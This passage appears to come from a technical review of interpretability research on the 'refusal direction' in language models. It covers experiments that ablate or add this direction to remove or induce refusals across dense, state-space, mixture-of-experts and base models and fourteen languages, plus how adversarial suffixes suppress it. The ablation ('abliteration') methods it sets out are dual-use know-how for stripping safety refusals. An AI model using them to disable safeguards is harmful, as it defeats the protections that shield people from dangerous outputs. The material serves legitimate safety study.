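Leung repeated the experiment on models small enough for a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and Leung used separate requests to calculate the direction and to test it. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase. Because this measure is crude, Leung set strict criteria for success and wrote them into the code before running any model. Ablating the direction had to lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 0.5, and the resulting rate had to be at least 0.25 lower than after ablating a random vector of the same length. Adding the direction had to raise the refusal rate on harmless requests by the same margins.

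The first model, Gemma 3 1B, refused only about 40% of the harmful requests in each of two random draws of prompts. Passing the test required a drop of 50 percentage points, so the model could not have passed whatever effect the direction had. Leung recorded that the model refused too rarely to test and switched models instead of lowering the pass mark.

Before any intervention, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request. Leung calculated a vector at each layer and kept the one from layer 14, which had the largest effect on validation prompts.

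| Intervention on Qwen2.5 1.5B | Refusal rate, harmful requests (vector ablated) | Refusal rate, harmless requests (vector added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Refusal direction | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Random vector | 1.00 | 0.09 |

A second run with new prompts and a newly calculated vector led to the same choice of layer. Refusal of harmful requests fell to 0.12 and refusal of harmless ones rose to 0.94. With the random vector, the rates were 1.00 and 0.19. These rates are consistent with a test set of only 32 requests, but the drop in refusals is too large to be due to chance.

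The harmless column is the better evidence, because a random vector is a stricter control for addition than for ablation, and adding one here caused no extra refusals. The starting refusal rate of 0.16 is odd, though, and means that either the model refused about one in six everyday requests or the phrase list misclassified some answers as refusals. The test was also easier than the original in one respect, because Leung took the harmful test requests from the same collection as the requests used to find the vector, while Arditi and colleagues tested on a different collection.

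### Why a model that seldom refuses is a poor test

If a model refuses 5 of 100 harmful requests and ablation lowers this to 2, the change could easily be noise. Gemma 3 1B refuses often enough for a test, since a fall from 40 refusals to none on 100 prompts would be far outside sampling error. Leung's minimum refusal rate of 0.5 was a convention, and a lower minimum would have allowed the test.

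Finding the right vector is the greater difficulty. If a model answers 60% of the harmful requests, most of the activations in the harmful average come from prompts it was about to answer. The difference in means may then mostly reflect harmfulness or topic rather than whatever makes the model refuse. If ablating that vector fails to stop refusals, the model may still have a refusal direction that the method missed.

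An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping only the harmful prompts that the model refuses. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) does this in some tests of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If replies vary from run to run, the model will answer some of those prompts on a second attempt even without an intervention, so the experimenter also has to rerun the unmodified model for comparison.

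Weak starting refusal also complicates the tests on mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many small "expert" networks instead of a single MLP layer. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, subtracted the difference-in-means vector at one layer and had GPT-4o judge the replies to 100 JailbreakBench requests. OLMoE, a small model of this kind, answered 64% of the harmful requests before the subtraction and 90% after. This rise is evidence only about the minority of requests that OLMoE refused to begin with.

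A system prompt can make a model refuse more often, which leaves more refusal for the experiment to remove. Mixtral 8x7B answered 46% of the requests without a system prompt and 8% with a brief instruction to refuse. Subtracting the vector raised these figures to 92% and 77%. The test with the system prompt measures refusal on instruction, which in Llama-2 did not depend on the refusal direction alone.

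### Newer releases and other designs

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest repetition on a newer dense model. It calculated the refusal direction from 128 AdvBench and 128 Alpaca prompts and tested it on 100 of each. In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, ablation lowered the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.98 to 0.01, and addition raised it on harmless ones from 0 to 1.00, results as clear as any in the original paper.

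They also tested a version of Llama-3.1 8B that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. It refused 99% of harmful requests, and ablating its own refusal direction left 79% of those refusals in place. Adding the direction still made it refuse every harmless request, so the direction was enough to cause refusal, but most refusals did not require it.

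Labunets found something similar by testing OLMo 2 1B at successive stages of its training, with 60 AdvBench prompts and a classifier as judge. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation reduced refusal much less than it did at the later stages. The vectors from each stage pointed in nearly the same direction, so a change of direction does not explain the difference.

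Learning to refuse from examples can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen and Yi in the original experiment also learned that way, and ablation worked on them. The fine-tuning data for both weaker cases comes from the same institute, so a feature of that data may be responsible, but neither study isolates the cause.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a smaller test of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, removing the direction lowered refusal and adding it raised refusal. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, removing the direction made refusal less likely when the questions were open-ended, but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter when they were multiple-choice. This is what one would expect if the direction affects whether a model answers but not its knowledge.

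Young (2026) compared earlier and later releases of several open model families in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested models whose architectures differ more from those in the original experiment. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running summary that it updates at each token. RWKV-6 also lacks attention but uses a different kind of recurrent update, and Zamba2 combines a state-space backbone with attention. If the refusal direction depended on attention, it should be missing from Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6.

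The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. The last two rows are Marbut and colleagues' results without a system prompt. The others are from Bosco and Srinivasan, who used Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Design | Before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Dense transformer | 2.5% | 50.5% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Dense transformer | 26.5% | 50.0% | 27.0% |
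| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | 10.5% | 41.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | State-space | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixture-of-experts | 46% | 92% | — |
| OLMoE | Mixture-of-experts | 64% | 90% | — |

The RWKV-6 and Zamba2 rows use a refusal direction transferred from Llama-3.1. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through two models, found the rotation that best aligns their activations, and applied it to the first model's refusal direction. In Falcon-Mamba, the transferred direction worked about as well as the native one (44.0% against 41.5%). The researchers take this as evidence that the models share a representation of refusal. However, they fitted the rotation on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so aligning the difference between the two groups was part of the fitting.

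The result is weakest in RWKV-6. Harmful answers rose by 52 points, but removing a random direction accounts for 29 of them, so almost any disturbance seems to make the model refuse less. In Zamba2, removing the direction from the output of the state-space part raised harmful answers to 93.3%, but removing it from the attention output raised them only to 16.7%.

In the mixture-of-experts models, Marbut and colleagues also built vectors from the output of one expert at a time. The best of these achieved on average 78% of the whole-layer vector's effect when the search could choose any layer, and 54% when it had to use the same layer and token as the whole-layer vector. The same method of building vectors also worked on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model.

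### What the result depends on

*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* repeats the experiment on one of the original thirteen models. Because unrelated requests could leave traces of topic in the vector, the paper uses 1,000 pairs of prompts, written by a language model, that differ mainly in intent, such as a question about causing an allergic reaction at a meal and one about avoiding it. Vectors from matched and randomly paired prompts worked almost equally well. At the same layer and strength, the average compliance score was 0.894 with matched pairs and 0.896 with random ones, although the replies were slightly more coherent with matched pairs (0.968 against 0.948).

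By contrast, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that in Qwen 3.5 2B, harmless prompts matched by topic gave a direction that did not change refusal, while unmatched prompts gave one that did. These studies differ in model, prompts and method, so they don't show when matching helps, but they do make it risky to assume that a more careful contrast gives a better vector.

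The choice of layer can decide the result in a small test. *Arditi Refusal Direction Lite Reproduction*, in the documentation for the software package Vauban, describes a run on Qwen2.5 0.5B with four prompts in each set. The run selected layer 23 of 24, which the original selection rule would have excluded as too late. Adding the vector raised refusal-style replies from one in four to two in four, and subtracting it changed nothing. Four prompts are too few to settle anything about removing the direction, and the documentation presents the run as a calibration check.

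Where in a layer the experimenter measures the activations can matter too. To strengthen refusal against attacks on the model's safety training, Bosco and Srinivasan compared vectors from the residual stream with vectors from the output that a single component adds to it. On Falcon-Mamba, the component-output vector cut the attack success rate to 6.0% wherever they added it, but with the residual-stream vector the rate was 100%. This only partly conflicts with the original paper, whose vectors all come from the residual stream, because the residual-stream vector failed at the high strengths Bosco and Srinivasan used and could work at some lower ones.

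Many of the replies in such failures were gibberish. In a related comparison on Falcon-Mamba, Llama Guard 3 labelled all 600 replies to harmful requests unsafe, although only 9.5% were coherent. A high rate of "unsafe" replies is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless someone also checks that the replies make sense.

Results for Llama-3.1 8B show how much the choice of measure can matter. Du and colleagues counted refusal phrases and found that the model refused 1% of harmful requests after ablation. Yet Llama Guard 3 classified only 50.5% of its replies as unsafe in Bosco and Srinivasan's test, and 62% in the *COSMIC* study. Some of the gap must come from differences in prompts and vectors, and some probably comes from replies that contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, like the flat-Earth answer in the original experiment.

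Human checks suggest that language-model judges are usable but imperfect. Six human raters agreed with Marbut and colleagues' judge on 85% of a sample of 750 replies. Bosco and Srinivasan found that two raters agreed with their main judge 94.8% of the time, but when they ran four automatic judges on the same replies, all four agreed on only 72.8%. A ten-point difference between two studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their models.

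### Choosing a direction without refusal phrases

Instead of looking for a refusal's opening words, *COSMIC* compares activations inside the model. If a candidate vector works, harmless requests with the vector added should produce activations like those of untouched harmful requests, and harmful requests with it ablated should produce activations like those of untouched harmless ones. For each candidate, the method calculates

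$$S = \cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average activations on harmless and harmful requests, $+$ marks addition and $-$ marks ablation. It takes these averages from the tenth of the layers where the two kinds of request differ most, and picks the candidate with the highest $S$. On eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the chosen vectors generally worked about as well as those from the phrase-based rule.

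The harder test used a system prompt that makes a model refuse every request, so the opening words of a reply don't show whether the request was harmful. The table gives the share of unsafe replies to 512 harmful requests after ablation, measured without the system prompt.

| Model | Refuse-everything prompt used only when selecting the vector | Also used when calculating the vector |
|---|---|---|
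| Llama-3.1 8B | 63% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 5% |

The results in the middle column are within two points of those under normal conditions, so the selection step does not need visible differences in refusal. For the last column, the experimenters calculated the vector while the model was refusing both sets of requests, so the difference between the two averages must come mostly from harm or something that goes with it. That vector still removed refusal in both Llama models, which favours the view that the direction represents harm, but it mostly failed to do so in Qwen2.5 72B.

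The standard method failed on Gemma 2 27B. The phrase-based rule did not select a vector, and ablating the one chosen by *COSMIC* produced no unsafe replies. The paper reports 53% unsafe replies for a variant that resets each activation to the average for harmless prompts instead of to zero, but its discussion of limitations says this variant could not remove refusal from the model.

*COSMIC* is only indirect evidence about models that word their refusals unusually. Its test case was a model that refuses everything, and it still counted stock phrases to measure how often adding a vector caused refusal. Its method removes one reason the experiment might fail on models with unusual wording, because experimenters no longer have to guess the opening words of a refusal.

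*COSMIC* also tests adding the refusal direction to five models that seldom refused, three weakened by its own method and two by other developers' training. Such models are poorly suited to testing whether the direction is necessary for refusal, but they can be used to test whether it is sufficient. Adding the vector cut unsafe replies by 10 to 20 points with little extra refusal of harmless requests. Doubling or tripling its strength gave erratic results, and in Gemma 2 9B it made harmful answers more common than before the vector was added. This suggests that refusal does not simply increase with distance along the direction.

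### When a model learns to refuse in many ways

The wording of refusals may also affect how well a single direction works, because of how training shapes activations. When a model learns to begin a refusal with a particular token, each training step pushes its final-layer activation towards the vector for that token. If every example begins with "I", all the pushes share a direction. Labunets measures the spread of such vectors by their stable rank, which is the sum of their squared lengths divided by the part of that sum that lies along their strongest common direction. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie along one line. Applied to the opening tokens themselves, it reduces to

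$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the most common opening token}}$$

so refusals that all open alike score 1, and eight equally common openings score 8.

Labunets tested whether variety in refusal wording matters by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60% of the prompts, so that ablation would have a similar amount of refusal to remove. Versions with more varied openings had more spread-out activations, and ablation removed less of their refusal. The experiment used one small model and a few dozen prompts, and Labunets doubts that varied wording alone would be a complete defence. Still, the result gives a reason why two models that refuse equally often might respond differently to the same ablation.

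## Carrying the direction to base models and other languages

If training shapes the refusal direction, a direction found in one model or language may not work in another. Researchers have tested this by comparing chat models with the base models they were trained from, and by comparing languages within a single chat model.

Comparing a chat model with its base model, or one language with another, involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the direction is present in both settings, which researchers check by comparing vectors or activations. The second is that it causes refusal in both, which they can check only by adding or ablating it. The third is that the same kind of training produced it in both, which depends on the data each model learned from and can't be determined from the activations.

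### The chat direction inside base models

A chat model is a base model trained further, so the coordinates of the two models' residual streams have roughly the same meaning, and a vector from one can work in the other. This isn't true of models trained separately. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a steering vector from LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and applied it to Llama-3 8B, where it had no effect. The paper concludes that the direction is specific to diffusion models, but a raw vector would probably fail even if both models represented refusal in the same way, because their coordinates are unrelated. Bosco and Srinivasan had to fit a rotation between models before their transfer worked.

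Arditi and colleagues asked whether the refusal direction exists before safety training or is created by it. They ran each of four chat models and its base model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and measured the cosine similarity between each last-token activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They inferred that the representation exists before safety training and that the training repurposes it for refusal.

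The measurement is good evidence that the direction is present in base models, but it doesn't show that they use it to refuse, because the team did not intervene on them. A model trained on much of the web has presumably learned to tell fraud from cooking, and a direction that tracks this difference would give the same result even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

### Base models that already refuse

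Arditi and colleagues described refusal as developing only during fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that models can refuse before fine-tuning.

A base model continues text, so it needs a prompt that makes a reply the natural continuation. The ordinary chat template worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. With Gemma 2 9B, it mostly produced repeated instructions or nonsense, so the team changed the reply's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA 1 7B, they used the format of Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on it. They left out Vicuna's system prompt because it describes a helpful and polite assistant, and the base model might have picked up the behaviour from the description.

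On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the three base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The team counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase, which probably missed some of the base models' less conventional refusals.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly change the refusal rate, so the exact figure means little. In the discussion under the post, one participant reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model with known training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant, and 100% with Vicuna's system prompt. Another participant suggested that the word "assistant" causes much of the refusal, since a base model would predict fewer refusals from a "henchman".

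Kissane and colleagues then calculated refusal directions from 32 pairs of instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat version, and applied both to the base model. Adding either direction raised refusal of harmful requests above 88% and made the base models refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. The chat direction therefore had a causal effect on refusal in these two base models, both when added and when ablated, which the cosine similarities could not show. They concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism that the base models already used.

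Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so LLaMA 1 can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts posted online, as the other two models might have. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own vector often produced what the team called "incompetent refusals", in which the model claimed not to understand or to be unable to help. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's own direction worked, but ablating the base model's did not.

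One explanation is that newer base models have absorbed the style and mechanism of chat model refusals from the web. Another is that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction. The study included only one model of its kind, so the team could not separate the two explanations.

### What chat training changes

Du and colleagues also calculated refusal directions separately in base and chat models, including Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that the two directions differ. The chat model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the chat model. The direction separating true from false statements, by contrast, was very similar before and after chat training and transferred well, so the method can find matching directions when they exist.

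This result can be consistent with that of Arditi and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. In the earlier toy example, the chat model's refusal vector $r$ is (3, 0, −4). Suppose the base model's own difference in means is (0, 12, −5). Its projection onto $\hat{r}$ is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so harmful requests lie well ahead of harmless ones along the chat direction, as Arditi and colleagues found. But its cosine similarity with $r$ is only 4/13, or about 0.31. Ablating the base vector would leave $r$ with 95% of its length, which would explain why the base direction has so little effect in the chat model.

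Noise in the estimates seems unlikely to explain a low similarity. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recalculated refusal directions on resampled prompts in versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The cosine similarity between estimates stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the Qwen3 chat models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8.

Labunets offers evidence that refusal training builds part of the direction. Ablation had a negligible effect on the base version of OLMo 2 1B, but that version refused little, perhaps too little for an effect to show. A direction that worked appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Labunets also calculated how a small training step towards the first token of a refusal would move the model's activations. The average movement partly lined up with the refusal direction, as one would expect if many such steps had helped to create it.

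The term "base model" has also become less clear. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Qwen2's developers put synthetic text and instruction data into pretraining, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Some developers deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which one party politely refuses the other's request and explains why, and added these to the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining and tested the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% on two versions trained with reflections.

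If a chat direction works in a base model, chat training may therefore have reused an older concept of harm, or the base model may already have seen thousands of refusals. The interventions cannot distinguish these explanations. LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest that a model can learn some refusal without any of this material, but the single direction worked worst in LLaMA 1.

### Fourteen languages

Comparing languages avoids some of these problems, because each comparison uses a single chat model. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate the original experiment's English prompts into thirteen other languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They checked the translations by translating the harmful test prompts back into English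 and comparing their meaning with the originals, using a standard similarity score. Most languages scored above 80 out of 100, and Yoruba scored 72.

The original rule for selecting the direction depends on the words that open a refusal, which differ by language. The team therefore ran each model on harmful and harmless prompts in every language and noted which opening tokens were typical of its replies to the harmful ones. German refusals tended to begin with "Ich" and Japanese ones with an apology. The team also dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, so that the average would reflect refused requests. They then calculated the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each language and tested it on 572 harmful ones. They translated non-English replies into English and used the WildGuard classifier to detect refusals.

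Without any intervention, the models refused less reliably in some languages. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B was much more consistent, complying with 56.6% in Yoruba and under 8% in every other language. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and they do not count Yoruba as safety-aligned.

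Ablating the English direction raised compliance sharply in every safety-aligned language, across models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The team then calculated directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating any one of these directions brought compliance close to or above 90% in all the safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely. The Yoruba direction generally did not, although it transferred better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

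Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B also worked, cutting compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

To check whether ablation had simply damaged the model, the team compared the refusal direction with two other candidate vectors in Llama-3.1 8B, on English prompts. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and barely changed general knowledge scores. Ablating a candidate from layer 12 left refusal at 100%. Ablating one from layer 3 lowered refusal to 55%, but the model's score on school science questions fell from 52.4 to 32.8. These candidates are a tougher control than random vectors because they come from the same subtraction at other layers and tokens.

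### Why a shared direction still leaves gaps

Llama-3.1 8B refuses much less in Korean than in English, which is puzzling if the same direction controls refusal in both languages. Wang and colleagues found that the directions for different languages are nearly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in languages other than English. The harmful prompts that the model answered lie between the harmful and harmless groups.

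The toy example shows how this could work. The harmful mean has a projection of 2.4 on the refusal direction and the harmless mean −2.6. Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection is above 0. With an English harmful average of 2.4, a harmful prompt can score well below average and still be refused. If the harmful average in another language were 0.4, many harmful prompts would fall below 0 and the model would answer them, even though it applies the same rule in both languages. Ablation would still remove the remaining refusals, and adding the English vector would move the harmful prompts that fell below 0 back above it.

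Wang and colleagues tested this in six languages. They subtracted the average activation of refused harmful prompts from that of answered ones. Adding this vector to the activations of refused prompts made the models comply with 20% to 100% of them, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from those of answered prompts reduced compliance to at most 25%. A prompt's position relative to these two groups therefore affects whether the model refuses it.

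Their measure of separation is less convincing. They used the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score, averaged over all points, is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The table shows this score and the share of harmful requests that each model answered before any intervention.

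| Language | Llama-3.1 8B: complied | Llama-3.1 8B: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: complied | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in both models, and in Gemma the ranking fits the explanation fairly well. In Llama, Yoruba is better separated than German, yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Yoruba harmful prompts forming a compact group. The score also doesn't reflect where the groups lie, so two well-separated groups that are both on the "do not refuse" side would score highly even though the model would answer everything.

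### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, meaning one with little text and few tools for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Farsi). The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with before and after ablating the direction from each language.

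| Requests in | No intervention | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

Ablating either the English or the Belarusian direction removed nearly all refusals in both languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

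High compliance in the bottom two rows doesn't mean that a direction worked, because the model was already answering most of those requests. To allow for this, Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room each ablation used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate. A value of 1 means that all remaining refusals disappeared, and 0 that nothing changed. The English direction scores about 0.8 on Bashkir and 0.9 on Tajik, so it works there despite the small rise in the raw figures. The Tajik direction scores 0.00 on Tajik and 0.06 on Bashkir.

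Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model seldom refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language. The table doesn't fully support this. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian ($\Delta$ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English ($\Delta$ = 0.30), so the direction clearly carries something that the model uses to refuse. The $\Delta$ of zero on Tajik is also imprecise. The model already complied with 92% of Tajik requests before ablation, so the 95% confidence interval for compliance afterward (89.9% to 94.1%) corresponds to a $\Delta$ anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.26.

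Adding a direction is a better test in these languages because the model has a lot of room to refuse more. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik when the direction is added, though less consistently than in Belarusian.

At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with it, but the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity about −0.01). Across all layers, the Bashkir vectors were most similar to the English direction at around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik ones at around layers 20 to 25, which a comparison at one layer would miss. It is also hard to calculate a good refusal vector from a language in which the model refuses only about one harmful request in ten, for the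 same reason that Gemma 3 1B was a poor test case.

Scarce data alone doesn't explain the pattern. A standard scale of language resources puts Belarusian in the same class as Thai, two classes above Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian is also close to Russian, so the model may understand it largely through Russian. Translation quality could matter too, since the model may answer a harmful request only because the translation obscures the harm. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. The study also tested only one model, so the shifts between layers may be specific to Qwen.

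*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that a language-independent refusal direction holds in some model architectures but fails in others. Whether it held depended on how much a model's internal features for safety were mixed with those that identify the language. Where it failed, the features for harmless content depended more on the language than the features for harm did.

### Same direction, different training

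A direction that works in fourteen languages could come from safety training in all of them, or from safety training in English that carried over because the model represents meaning in much the same way in every language. Wang and colleagues can't tell which from their interventions, because they studied models that companies had already trained and did not vary the training.

Experiments suggest that refusal training carries over only partly between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to refuse in English did not make it safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. The study measured behaviour rather than directions, so its results fit with Wang and colleagues' account, in which models share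 a refusal direction across languages but often fail to place harmful requests far enough along it.

On that account, the fault lies in recognising harm, before the refusal direction comes into play. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in Sarvam-30B, an open mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages, the refusal direction is almost at right angles to the harm-detection axis at every layer. In a model like this, a vector that removes refusal in every language would reveal little about whether the model had detected the harm in any of them.

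## The components that write and read the direction

Directional ablation shows that a chat model needs the refusal direction to refuse, but not which parts of the model put the direction into the residual stream or respond to it there. A component writes to a direction when its output has a part along it, and reads a direction when its output depends on how much of that direction is in its input. Writing is easier to measure because it needs only arithmetic on a single run of the model.

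### Splitting the projection into parts

An activation in the residual stream is the sum of the embedding $e$, the outputs $a_h$ of the attention heads so far, and the outputs $m_l$ of the MLP layers so far. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the projection on the refusal direction splits in the same way:

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = \hat{r} \cdot e + \sum_h \hat{r} \cdot a_h + \sum_l \hat{r} \cdot m_l$$

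Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution, and measuring these terms is called direct feature attribution. Suppose four components produced the toy activation (5, 2, 1), whose projection on $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0, −0.8) is 2.2.

| Component | Output | Length of output | Projection on $\hat{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −2, 2) | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Head A | (3, 0, −1) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
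| Head B | (0, 4, 0) | 4.0 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | (5, 2, 1) | 5.5 | 2.2 |

Head B writes the longest vector but contributes nothing to the refusal direction, because its output is perpendicular to it. Head A contributes more than the total because the embedding contributes in the opposite direction.

A head's large contribution on harmful requests may be unrelated to harm. If Head A wrote 2.6 on harmful requests and 2.5 on harmless ones, only 0.1 would separate the two groups. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) accounts for this by scoring each head on how much its projection differs between two contrasting sets of prompts.

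The components' contributions must also add up to the total, which checks the calculation. OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, rescales the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that omitting this step from the attribution made the sum 3.05 times the actual total. With the rescaling included, the ratio was 0.9999.

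Direct attribution counts only what a component writes along the refusal direction. If a head writes something else and a later head turns that into the refusal direction, the method credits only the later head.

### Eight heads in Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues used the method to study adversarial suffixes, which are strings that people find by automated search and add to the end of a harmful request to make a model answer it. Most look like nonsense. The team found one that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and tested it on 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

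At the last token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. A random suffix left the similarity high, while the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

The team then ranked the attention heads by their direct contribution to the direction on harmful requests and examined the top eight. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contribution, compared with both the plain request and the random suffix. At the last token, the eight heads normally attend mainly to the request, which contains the harmful content, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead.

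The random suffix is an important control for two effects. Any extra text can draw some attention away from the request, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1. The eight scores could also have fallen simply because the team picked the highest ones. Both effects would appear with a random suffix too, so neither explains the difference.

Arditi and colleagues say that their analysis covers one model and one suffix and isn't a full account of how such suffixes work. The model, Qwen 1.8B, was the smallest of their thirteen. They chose to inspect eight heads, so that number isn't an estimate of how many matter. They also measured the changes without reversing them. A stronger test would force the eight heads to attend to the request again, with the suffix still present, and check whether the model refused again.

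### How researchers test for reading

An attention head does two separate things, which *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes as two circuits. One sets the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine how much the head at token $i$ takes from each earlier token $j$. The other, a matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what it takes and how it writes that into the stream. Leaving out the rescaling of vectors, the head's output is

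$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

An attention head can read a direction by using it to determine where to attend, or by copying it from the tokens it attends to. MLP layers can also read the direction, as can the final step that turns the last activation into word scores.

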